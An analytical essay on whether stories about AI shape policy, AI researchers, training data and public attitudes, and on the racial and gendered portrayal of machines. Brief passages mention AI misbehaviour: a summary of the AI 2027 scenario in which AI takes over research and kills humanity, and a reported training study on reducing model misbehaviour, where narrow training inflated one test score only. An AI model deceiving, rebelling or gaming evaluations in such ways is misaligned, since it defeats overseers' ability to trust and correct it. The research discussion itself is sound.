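Forty years later, President Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* one weekend at Camp David with Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff. The film's villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. On 30 October 2023, Biden signed an executive order requiring leading AI developers to share safety test results with the government. *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), an Associated Press report from that day, described the viewing. Reed said that even if Biden had not been worried about AI beforehand, the film gave him "plenty more to worry about".

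Two days later, Fortune (2023) reported that the film "helped inspire" the order. Reed had not quite said that, and his remark is compatible with Biden having been worried long before he saw the film. Biden had already discussed AI with civil society advocates in San Francisco in June, before the film came out on 11 July, according to WFMK, a Michigan radio station. His science advisers and his cabinet each discussed AI at two meetings in the months before officials drafted the order.

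Boak and O'Brien also trace one of the executive order's main provisions, the labelling of AI-generated material, to a source other than the film. Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog and had heard how a program could clone a voice from three seconds of speech. The prospect of such fakes led him to prioritise labelling, particularly to protect older people from telephone fraud.

The film therefore passes only one part of the test, which is whether the decision-maker noticed it. It may have added to Biden's sense of urgency, but he was already concerned, and nobody has identified a provision that he would have left out if he hadn't seen it. Fortune's report exaggerated Reed's joke, which shows how easily claims about the influence of stories can be inflated.

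### The campaign against killer robots

Campaigners can also bring stories into politics. In *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter (2016) studied the movement to ban autonomous weapons by interviewing leading advocates and observing key campaign events. Much earlier writing had asserted that popular culture and world politics were connected without examining how people in politics used popular culture. Carpenter used the observations to develop what political scientists call constitutive theories, in which fiction supplies some of the ideas through which people understand an issue, even if it does not cause a particular decision.

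The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots chose a name that recalls science fiction. Carpenter cites two 2014 articles by Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, entitled "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots". Human Rights Watch had published its case against the weapons in 2012, two years before the remake of *RoboCop* reached cinemas, so the film cannot have started the campaign. The campaigners used it to draw attention to a position they already held.

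Older films such as *The Terminator* came before the debate, but almost everyone in it had grown up with them, including the officials and soldiers who opposed a ban, so familiarity with the films cannot explain who took which side. Campaigns against weapons can also succeed without science fiction, as campaigners showed in 1997 when they secured a treaty against anti-personnel landmines.

Science fiction clearly influenced the campaign's language. Showing that it also influenced governments would require a case in which a delegation changed its position because of that language. Young and Carpenter's survey experiment gives some reason to doubt that it did, since the phrase "killer robots" had no significant effect on the opinions of the public as a whole.

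### Peers, manifestos and scenarios

Politicians sometimes worry about stories because they think other people believe them, as the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence did in *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* (2018). The committee described real AI as more mundane than the humanoid robots and all-capable voices of popular culture. Many of its witnesses from the field blamed Hollywood and sensational journalism for making the public too fearful and for directing attention to remote dangers such as superintelligence instead of present problems. The committee wanted ministers to build public confidence and explain the risks, but did not ask the government to correct the stories.

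The complaint shows that legislators considered AI narratives important, but it is not independent support for the Cambridge group's argument, because the Leverhulme Centre had sent the committee written evidence in December 2017. The 2018 report then cited the committee when it stated that prevalent narratives inform the public's expectations. Neither the committee nor the centre had measured this effect.

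Non-fictional stories may reach government more easily, because their writers set out to persuade officials. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) examines three of them, each from a different camp, as "sociotechnical imaginaries", or shared visions of the future that a society expects science and technology to bring about. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. The investor Marc Andreessen celebrates unrestricted technological growth in his manifesto. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) wants communities that AI has harmed to have the power to refuse it.

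Oldenburg and Papyshev compared how the texts describe the future, the present social order, the role of science and the room for human choice. They found that all three treat the future as nearly fixed. MIRI expects catastrophe unless governments halt development, Andreessen expects abundance unless they interfere, and DAIR expects deepening inequality unless communities resist. Andreessen also uses fiction against his critics by associating their caution with *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator*.

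Oldenburg and Papyshev then found similar assumptions in laws and policies. The European Union's AI Act sorts uses of AI into risk categories in advance, as though the dangers were already known. Biden's order applied special rules to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as though more computing always meant more danger.

A resemblance alone does not show influence. The MIRI text dates from 2025, two years after Biden's order, so the order could at most have drawn on earlier statements of the same ideas. Regulators might also choose a computing threshold because computing is easy to measure before anyone has tested a model. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that it is unclear how such ideas reach policymakers, and propose interviews to find out. They also cite a study by Bakiner (2023) of 302 responses to the draft AI Act. Comparing such responses with later changes to the text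 is a promising way to find written evidence, because it would show which groups' wording the legislators adopted.

The scenario *AI 2027* lies between forecast and fiction. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published it in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, as its AI systems take over AI research during a race with China. In one ending, the race continues and the AI kills humanity; in the other, the developers slow down and keep control.

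Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI became too dangerous, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause as well. In the scenario, that reasoning leads to disaster. Vance took the subject seriously but still saw the race as a reason for doubt about stopping, which shows that a reader can accept a story's premise without accepting its moral. His answer is not evidence that the scenario changed a decision.

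Governments also create AI narratives. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told US federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The order left the legal definition of AI unchanged, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Agencies may therefore have to call a program that sorts post "Super Intelligence", a term that once meant a machine more intelligent than any human. The order shows that the administration thought the name mattered, but not that a novel or film inspired the choice or that the new name will change how agencies regulate the technology.

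### Stories as evidence for governments

In *Storylistening* (2021), Sarah Dillon and Claire Craig argue that governments should treat stories as a kind of evidence, to consider alongside scientific and statistical evidence. They distinguish this from storytelling, in which a government or campaigner uses a story to persuade. The book developed from the AI Narratives project's workshop on nuclear power, GM crops and climate change. Craig had been a member of the project team and the Royal Society's chief science policy officer.

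In *Storylistening*, Sarah Dillon and Claire Craig assign four functions to stories. A story can offer a different point of view on a problem, and it can help create and hold together a group's identity. It can also serve as a model, a simplified world in which readers can follow causes to their effects. Finally, it can help people anticipate possible futures. None of these functions requires the story to be true or its events to be likely.

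Reagan's use of *WarGames* illustrates the third function, and it also shows that a government must then check the story against the facts. The film modelled how a single open telephone line could expose a military computer. Reagan asked Vessey whether the model was accurate, and Vessey answered based on what the Pentagon knew. If Vessey had reported that every military computer was sealed off, the right response would have been to do nothing, however exciting the film was.

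One objection to governments consulting novels is that vivid stories crowd out better evidence. A minister may remember a fictional drowned submarine crew long after forgetting statistics on real fraud. Stories also tend to be about dangers that have a villain and a climax. The 2018 report itself said that the reliability of digital infrastructure and bias in automated decisions are hard to turn into compelling narratives. A government that consulted novels might therefore focus even more on the dangers that already get most of the attention.

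Dillon and Craig answer that the stories are already part of public reasoning, and that officials will handle them better if they examine them openly with people trained to interpret them. This is partly persuasive, because an adviser who knows the genre could warn a minister that a rogue machine has a personality because the film needed a villain, and could suggest less famous stories about the same technology. But the adviser cannot tell from the stories which danger is most likely. The minister still needs engineers and statistics for that, so stories are more useful for raising questions than for settling them. Biden's order suggests that stories do not inevitably crowd out other concerns, since the film did not stop him from concentrating on fake voices and images.

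### What AI researchers read

Stories might also affect AI directly, by influencing the people who build it. For *What AI Researchers Read* (2023), Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed AI researchers in Britain about their reading. Their early findings, summarised in the 2018 report, indicated that science fiction had a significant influence on researchers in different parts of their lives. Science fiction might also contribute to the field's lack of diversity, if it attracts some kinds of people and puts off others.

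The report proposed a large survey to measure how science fiction influences researchers' choice of career, the direction of their research, the communities they form, their thinking about ethics and the way they explain their work to the public. These effects are very different, and stories could have some of them without changing what researchers build. For example, a woman might become a roboticist because she loved Asimov's stories at twelve, and use them to make friends at conferences or begin a public lecture, but spend her career on warehouse arms whose design owes nothing to them.

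Interviews can reveal such connections, but they can't reliably establish what would have happened without the books. People who enjoy computers often enjoy science fiction too, so researchers might have read these books and entered the field without one causing the other. Looking back, they may also overestimate the influence of a favourite novel. A survey would show how common the connections are, but to test whether the books affected career choices, it would need to include people who read them and became lawyers or nurses. Detailed case studies could add evidence that a survey cannot. The 2018 report mentions one by Schaffer on the literary influences behind Alan Turing's 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", which proposed judging a machine by whether it could pass for a human in written conversation.

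### Stories as training data

In *From Homer to HAL*, Dillon also suggested that more diverse stories could feed into "the language and data that feeds into actual AI systems". This was a brief remark about the future in 2018, but developers have since built chatbots by training language models on enormous collections of text, which include fiction and discussions of it. A model learns from this text what usually comes next. If AI characters in the text often lie or rebel, the model may learn that this is how an AI behaves, and it may draw on that pattern when developers train it to act as an AI assistant.

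Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tested part of this idea. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) reports that training older Claude models on stories in which AIs behave well helped to reduce misbehaviour, as did training them on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas. But training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved only its score on that test, not its results in separate audits. The useful training therefore seems to have been the kind that carried over to unfamiliar situations.

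This is more direct evidence of influence than anything available for presidents or researchers, because a developer can train copies of the same model on different material and compare what they do. Nobody can observe how 1983 would have gone without *WarGames*. The finding still covers only part of Dillon's suggestion. Anthropic deliberately trained on stories selected for the good conduct of their AI characters. A few robot villains scattered through a vast collection of ordinary text might have a much weaker effect, or one that later training removes. The success of the good examples also doesn't establish that bad ones caused the original misbehaviour.

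## Race and culture in stories about AI

One complaint in the 2018 report was that a narrow set of people write and appear in the best-known stories about AI. In *The Whiteness of AI*, Cave and Dihal (2020) extended the complaint to the machines, arguing that people in the English-speaking West imagine intelligent machines as White and that this reflects old beliefs about which people are intelligent. They use "White" for the ethnicity and "white" for the colour. Much of their argument depends on this distinction, because people don't necessarily see a white-coloured robot as ethnically White.

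### Do people see race in a robot?

To racialise a machine is to give it features that lead people to assign it a race, such as skin colour, facial features, a name or an accent. The main evidence that people respond to such features in robots comes from *Robots and racism* by Bartneck, Yogeeswaran and colleagues (2018). They recoloured pictures of Nao, a small humanoid robot, to match the skin of Black and White people in stock photographs. Depending on the experiment, 53 to 70 per cent of participants assigned the robot the race that its colouring suggested, and 7 to 20 per cent chose "does not apply".

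Bartneck and colleagues also used a video game in which players must shoot armed figures and spare unarmed ones. In the original version, which showed people, players shot an armed man more quickly if he was Black and decided more quickly to spare an unarmed man if he was White. The team found a similar bias against robots with Black colouring.

Ogunyale, Bryant and Howard (2018), in *Does Removing Stereotype Priming Remove Bias?*, objected that answering questions about race beforehand had primed these participants to think in racial terms. They showed 198 people videos of a 27-centimetre-tall robot, either black or white, making happy or angry gestures, and did not mention the robot's race. Its colour made no significant difference to which emotion people recognised or how intense they thought it was. People who ignore a small robot's colour when judging its gestures may still respond to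 colour when choosing a robot nurse.

In *From Human Bias to Robot Choice*, He, Zhang and Barfield (2025) asked 421 Americans to pick a robot for each of four jobs. Participants chose from six versions that differed only in colour. Four had human skin tones, one was silver and one was teal.

| Job | Chose the lightest skin tone | Chose the darkest skin tone | Chose silver or teal |
|---|---|---|---|
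| Hospital | 27.9% | 4.3% | 45.1% |
| Home tutoring | 23.5% | 6.7% | 55.1% |
| Construction | 8.8% | 19.0% | 52.5% |
| Sport | 8.1% | 20.0% | 48.7% |

The choices among skin tones follow stereotypes about who does which work. Loyalty to one's own group cannot explain them, because White participants chose the lightest robot for the hospital less often than any other group did. However, about half of all choices went to silver or teal rather than a human skin tone.

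Another 617 people first saw a picture of a human professional at work. When the professional fitted the stereotype for the job, such as a White hospital worker, the odds of people choosing the robot that matched the professional's race were almost six times as high as when the professional did not fit it. Priming explains only part of this difference, since people who saw no picture also chose light robots most often of the four skin tones for hospital work.

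### White plastic and White faces

Cave and Dihal used examples of robots, voice assistants, stock images and films to argue that designers and storytellers usually racialise AI as White. In *Do robots have race?*, Sparrow (2019) examined 125 humanoid robots in a research database and found that 90 were mostly or entirely white and only three were mainly black or brown.

Cave and Dihal point out that even voice assistants, which have no skin color, speak the standard English of the White middle class. They repeat an anecdote from the sociologist Ruha Benjamin about a former Apple employee who worked on speech recognition for Siri. The team was adding Australian, Singaporean and Indian English, and the employee asked about African American English. The boss replied, "Well, Apple products are for the premium market."

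In film, White actors play the Terminator, RoboCop and the artificial humans of *Blade Runner*, and voice HAL 9000 and Samantha, the operating system in *Her*. Cave and Dihal name the television series *Westworld* and *Humans* as recent exceptions. Because these are famous examples rather than a representative sample, they cannot show what share of fictional machines are White, but they include many that most people could name.

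The evidence from stock images rests mainly on two Google searches made on 13 April 2020. Most results for "artificial intelligence" were abstract pictures of brains and circuits, but two showed White human hands and two showed white humanoid robots. A search for "artificial intelligence robot" produced many more white machines. *The White of the AI* (2021), a hostile opinion piece in Quillette, complained that the paper contained only 39 images and that its 18 robot pictures showed fewer than ten different robots. It also complained that the paper left out *Westworld* and the white robot Pepper, but the paper discusses both.

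A larger test supports a weaker version of the claim. For *Detecting race and gender bias in visual representation of AI* (2021), Makhortykh, Urman and Ulloa used automated browsers to search for "artificial intelligence" on six search engines in February 2020, including China's Baidu and Russia's Yandex. On the Western engines, most of the human-like images had no identifiable race because they showed, for example, bluish figures or schematic brains. Nearly all the others were white, and non-white figures appeared only on the non-Western engines.

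Makhortykh and colleagues followed Cave and Dihal in counting white material as White, however, so their results cannot answer the other objection in Quillette, that a robot made of white plastic suggests the White race no more than a white fridge does. The experiments by Bartneck and colleagues do not settle the matter either, because the researchers deliberately matched the robot's colour to human skin. Sparrow, a co-author of that research, regards the race of white robots as an open empirical question. He suspects that engineers choose white surfaces because classic science fiction made them look futuristic.

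Sparrow's best historical example is Rastus, a robot that the Westinghouse company exhibited in the United States in the 1930s. It had black rubber skin, and a newspaper called it a "Realistic Mechanical Negro". Sparrow reasons that if black rubber could make a robot Black, white plastic may make one White. But Rastus also had caricatured facial features and a sharecropper's overalls, so colour was not the only cue to its race. Cave and Dihal's claim is therefore well supported for machines with White actors' faces, but much less so for machines that are only white in colour.

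### Explaining the pattern

The simplest explanation for portraying intelligent machines as White is that White designers and film-makers treat White people as the standard human being and copy that standard without thinking. Cave and Dihal accept this as part of the answer but argue that there must be a further reason, because the same industries have often portrayed aliens as non-White. For example, Ming the Merciless, the emperor who threatens Earth in *Flash Gordon*, is a caricature of an East Asian tyrant.

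This inference is weaker than it looks, because an alien invader is a foreigner by definition, whereas an android is usually built in its creator's own society. A film-maker who thinks of White people as "us" might therefore make the android White and the alien non-White without holding any special belief about intelligence. Ming rules a planet but is not portrayed as White, so power alone evidently does not make a character White.

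Cave and Dihal offer two further explanations. The first is that people expect AI to have intelligence, professional standing and power, which Western culture has long attributed mainly to White people. Europeans justified colonial rule by claiming to be more intelligent than the people they ruled, and universities and professions long excluded people of colour. On this account, White audiences can imagine being replaced only by a superior version of themselves. The plot of *Blade Runner*, for example, resembles a slave revolt, but the rebels are White.

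Cave and Dihal's other explanation is that a story in which White machines cook and clean can show wealthy households enjoying their leisure without the working-class women of colour whose work provides much of it in reality. Cave and Dihal call this a White utopia and cite advertisements in which household robots serve White middle-class families.

Together, these explanations account for both White masterminds and White servants, which makes them hard to test against films. The choices recorded by He and colleagues fit the first explanation better than the second, since people preferred light robots for tutoring and hospital work but not for construction. However, the people choosing were members of the public, not designers. Cave and Dihal describe their method as qualitative and quote another scholar's view that the study of Whiteness relies on evidence "more interpretive than tangible".

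### Gender and different kinds of Whiteness

Park (2021), in *More than Skin Deep*, agreed with Cave and Dihal that AI is predominantly White but thought they had paid too little attention to gender. Male engineers often build machines that resemble an idealised daughter, wife or secretary rather than themselves. Sophia, a talking robot from Hanson Robotics, wears lipstick and eyeshadow, and its maker said he based its features partly on Audrey Hepburn and his wife.

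In the pictures from the Google search, by contrast, Park found that 14 of the 18 robots had features such as heavy brows, square jaws and broad shoulders, and that none of them smiled. Illustrators thus tend to imagine AI as a solitary male thinker, while companies sell it as an attentive female assistant. Films portray the makers of AI more uniformly as men. In *Who makes AI?*, Cave, Dihal, Eleanor Drage and Kerry McInerney (2023) found that only about 8 per cent of the AI scientists in influential films from 1920 to 2020 were women.

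Park also observed that White machines are not always intelligent or powerful. Some are innocent children, and Odi, an outdated android in *Humans*, is losing his memory. Park argued that the Terminator does not represent idealised Whiteness, because he is a grotesquely muscled figure of the night who hunts a White mother. In their reply, *Race and AI*, Cave and Dihal (2021) read the same muscles as a sign of the mind's mastery over the body, which is part of how Whiteness is idealised. Schwarzenegger's physique can support either reading, and it is hard to think of evidence that would decide between them.

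"The Whiteness of AI", a 2020 paper by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, argues that portrayals of AI can be varied without being racially diverse. White machines can be children, lovers, killers or geniuses because Western culture treats White people as individuals who can be anything. Machines with other racial features are limited to a few stereotyped parts. In *Ex Machina*, the White android Ava is eloquent and clever enough to escape. Kyoko, who looks East Asian, is a silent servant whom her maker uses for sex. Jasmine, a Black android, appears without a head.

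*Ex Machina* supports the claim that non-White machines get narrower roles, but it is a poor example of a White utopia, since people of colour are central to the plot. Oscar Isaac, a Hispanic actor, plays Nathan, the genius who invents the androids. A Mongolian actor plays an android who destroys her own arms while trying to break out. Several of Nathan's discarded androids are White, and the android Ava covers her mechanical body with skin from an Asian one before she leaves. The White programmer who falls in love with Ava ends up locked inside the house.

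### The diversity dilemma

Park doubted that more diverse casting would solve the problem. Bender, the robot in the cartoon *Futurama*, comes from Mexico, but he is also a drunken gambler, and casting a Mexican actor would not change the stereotype. Cave and Dihal agreed, and drew on Sparrow's argument that designers of humanoid servants face a dilemma, because a White robot reinforces the idea that White people are the standard for humanity, while a Black robot that obeys orders recalls slavery.

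Designers could avoid signalling race by no longer making machines look human. The colour choices in the experiments by He and colleagues suggest that many users would not mind. But Cave and Dihal cite a study of psychotherapy chatbots in which people felt closer to a chatbot of their own race, especially if they were Black. Removing every sign of race may lose that benefit.

Writers can instead make the stereotype part of the plot, as in *Westworld*, where the android Maeve, played by the Black actor Thandiwe Newton, refuses her assigned role as a brothel madam and leads other androids to freedom. They can also give people of colour the parts that White machines usually get. In *Outside the Wire* (2021), Anthony Mackie plays an intelligent and morally complex android officer. Pabst (2021) describes *Afro Algorithms*, a short animated film about Aero, who becomes the world's first AI leader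 in 2220.

The benefit of such stories is harder to estimate because the harms they would address are uncertain. Cave and Dihal suggest three possible harms. White images of AI could influence who applies for jobs in the field and whom employers consider suitable. They could make officials even more inclined to trust a machine over a person from a marginalised group. They could also focus public debate on the jobs of White professionals, although poorer groups may suffer more from automation. Cave and Dihal present all three as needing further investigation, but a University of Cambridge press release stated as a certainty that people of colour will find it harder to build careers in AI because it is perceived as White. An employer could test whether images affect who applies by advertising the same AI job with different pictures and comparing the applicants.

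### Pictures made by AI

Image generators now produce many pictures of AI. *Generative AI models generate AI hype*, published by AI as Normal Technology, reported that over 90 per cent of the images of AI in an early test of the image generator Stable Diffusion contained humanoids. This is unsurprising, because image generators learn from existing pictures.

van Es and Nguyen (2024), in *Your friendly AI assistant*, spent a month asking ChatGPT to draw itself and analysed the 50 resulting images. The images were human-like and futuristic, as older pictures of AI tend to be, but they emphasised a friendly helper. They therefore resemble the sociable products that Park described more than the brooding robots in the 2020 search results. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, so the friendliness may reflect the company's choices as well as the pictures in the training data.

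Images of AI can use more colours without offering new ideas. Tania Duarte, who campaigns for better images of AI, said in Capacity Media's *AI's image problem* that bloggers and YouTubers were using image generators to reproduce the old clichés, occasionally with an orange robot instead of a white one. Cave and Dihal would call these pictures varied but not diverse. The orange robots also show that a machine's colour does not always represent a race.

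### Stories from other countries

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the English-speaking West. From 2018 to 2022, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence ran the Global AI Narratives project to understand how different cultures see the risks and benefits of AI and what influences those views. DeepMind's ethics group, the Templeton World Charity Foundation and the Leverhulme Trust funded the project. It led to *Imagining AI* (2023), a 25-chapter book edited by Cave and Dihal that covers Europe, the Americas and the Pacific, Africa, the Middle East and Asia. Most contributors interpret particular novels, artworks, philosophical traditions or policy documents, so the book shows the range of ideas in a region but not how many people hold them.

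Japan is the usual counter-example to Western fear of robots. One of its most famous robots is Doraemon, a robot cat from a comic that began in 1969. Like the Terminator, Doraemon travels back from the future to change one boy's fate. The Terminator comes to kill the boy's mother before he is born, while Doraemon comes to help Nobita, a lazy schoolboy whose bad luck has left his descendants poor. In a typical episode, Nobita borrows a gadget from Doraemon, uses it to show off or avoid work, and gets into trouble.

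The four hopes and four fears do not fit this story well. Doraemon offers ease and gratification, but he does not rebel or replace Nobita's human friends. He scolds the boy he serves, and nobody treats this as a loss of control. The trouble comes from Nobita's character, which a more obedient machine would not improve.

In their chapter on Japan, Hirofumi Katsuno and Daniel White are cautious about concluding that Japanese culture simply loves robots. They discuss engineers who try to build robots with *kokoro*, a word that covers heart, mind and feeling, and they treat Japan's supposed special bond with robots as a political idea as well as a cultural one. A government or company that wants to sell companion robots has reason to say that Japanese people have always been fond of them.

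In a chapter on China that begins with philosophy rather than fiction, Bing Song argues that Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism set human beings less sharply apart from the rest of the world than much Western thought does. Song thinks this helps to explain why Chinese thinkers have been less alarmed by the prospect of machines that rival humans. The fear that Cave and Dihal call inhumanity assumes that people have a fixed identity to lose, so a person who regards the self as always changing may find less to fear in altering it. Song's argument is about philosophers, however, and other people in China may never have thought about AI in these terms.

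The chapter by the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane shows a different limit of Cave and Dihal's scheme, which lists dominance as a hope and uprising as the fear that follows from it. Birhane argues that Western technology companies repeat the pattern of colonial rule by treating Africans as a source of data and selling them systems designed for other societies. The scheme makes sense for the people who own the machines, but for the people they dominate, the dominance itself is the danger, and it is greatest when the machines work exactly as intended.

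These chapters do not show that each country has a single, distinct story about AI. Japan also produced *Ghost in the Shell* (1995), in which a government program becomes conscious and escapes its makers, and an American studio made *WALL-E*, whose hero is a lovable robot. Films also cross borders, so a Japanese teenager may have grown up with both Doraemon and the Terminator. In describing *Imagining AI*, its publisher acknowledges that Hollywood dominates perceptions of AI in the English-speaking West "and beyond".

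### Opinion in different countries

The Ipsos survey *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, which covered 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. The Asian results are consistent with the idea that friendly robots in fiction make people friendlier towards AI.

But the attitudes could instead shape the stories, because studios make what their audiences already want. Something else could also produce both. In a country where new technology has recently made many families richer, people may welcome AI and enjoy cheerful robots for the same reason. Differences in age, trust in government and the kinds of jobs at risk could also affect the answers, and people in different cultures do not always use the words "excited" and "nervous" in the same way.

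People in Latin America are more excited about AI than people in the United States, even though audiences in Mexico and Brazil have also watched Hollywood's killer robots for decades. This is especially hard to reconcile with the idea that films explain the differences in attitudes.
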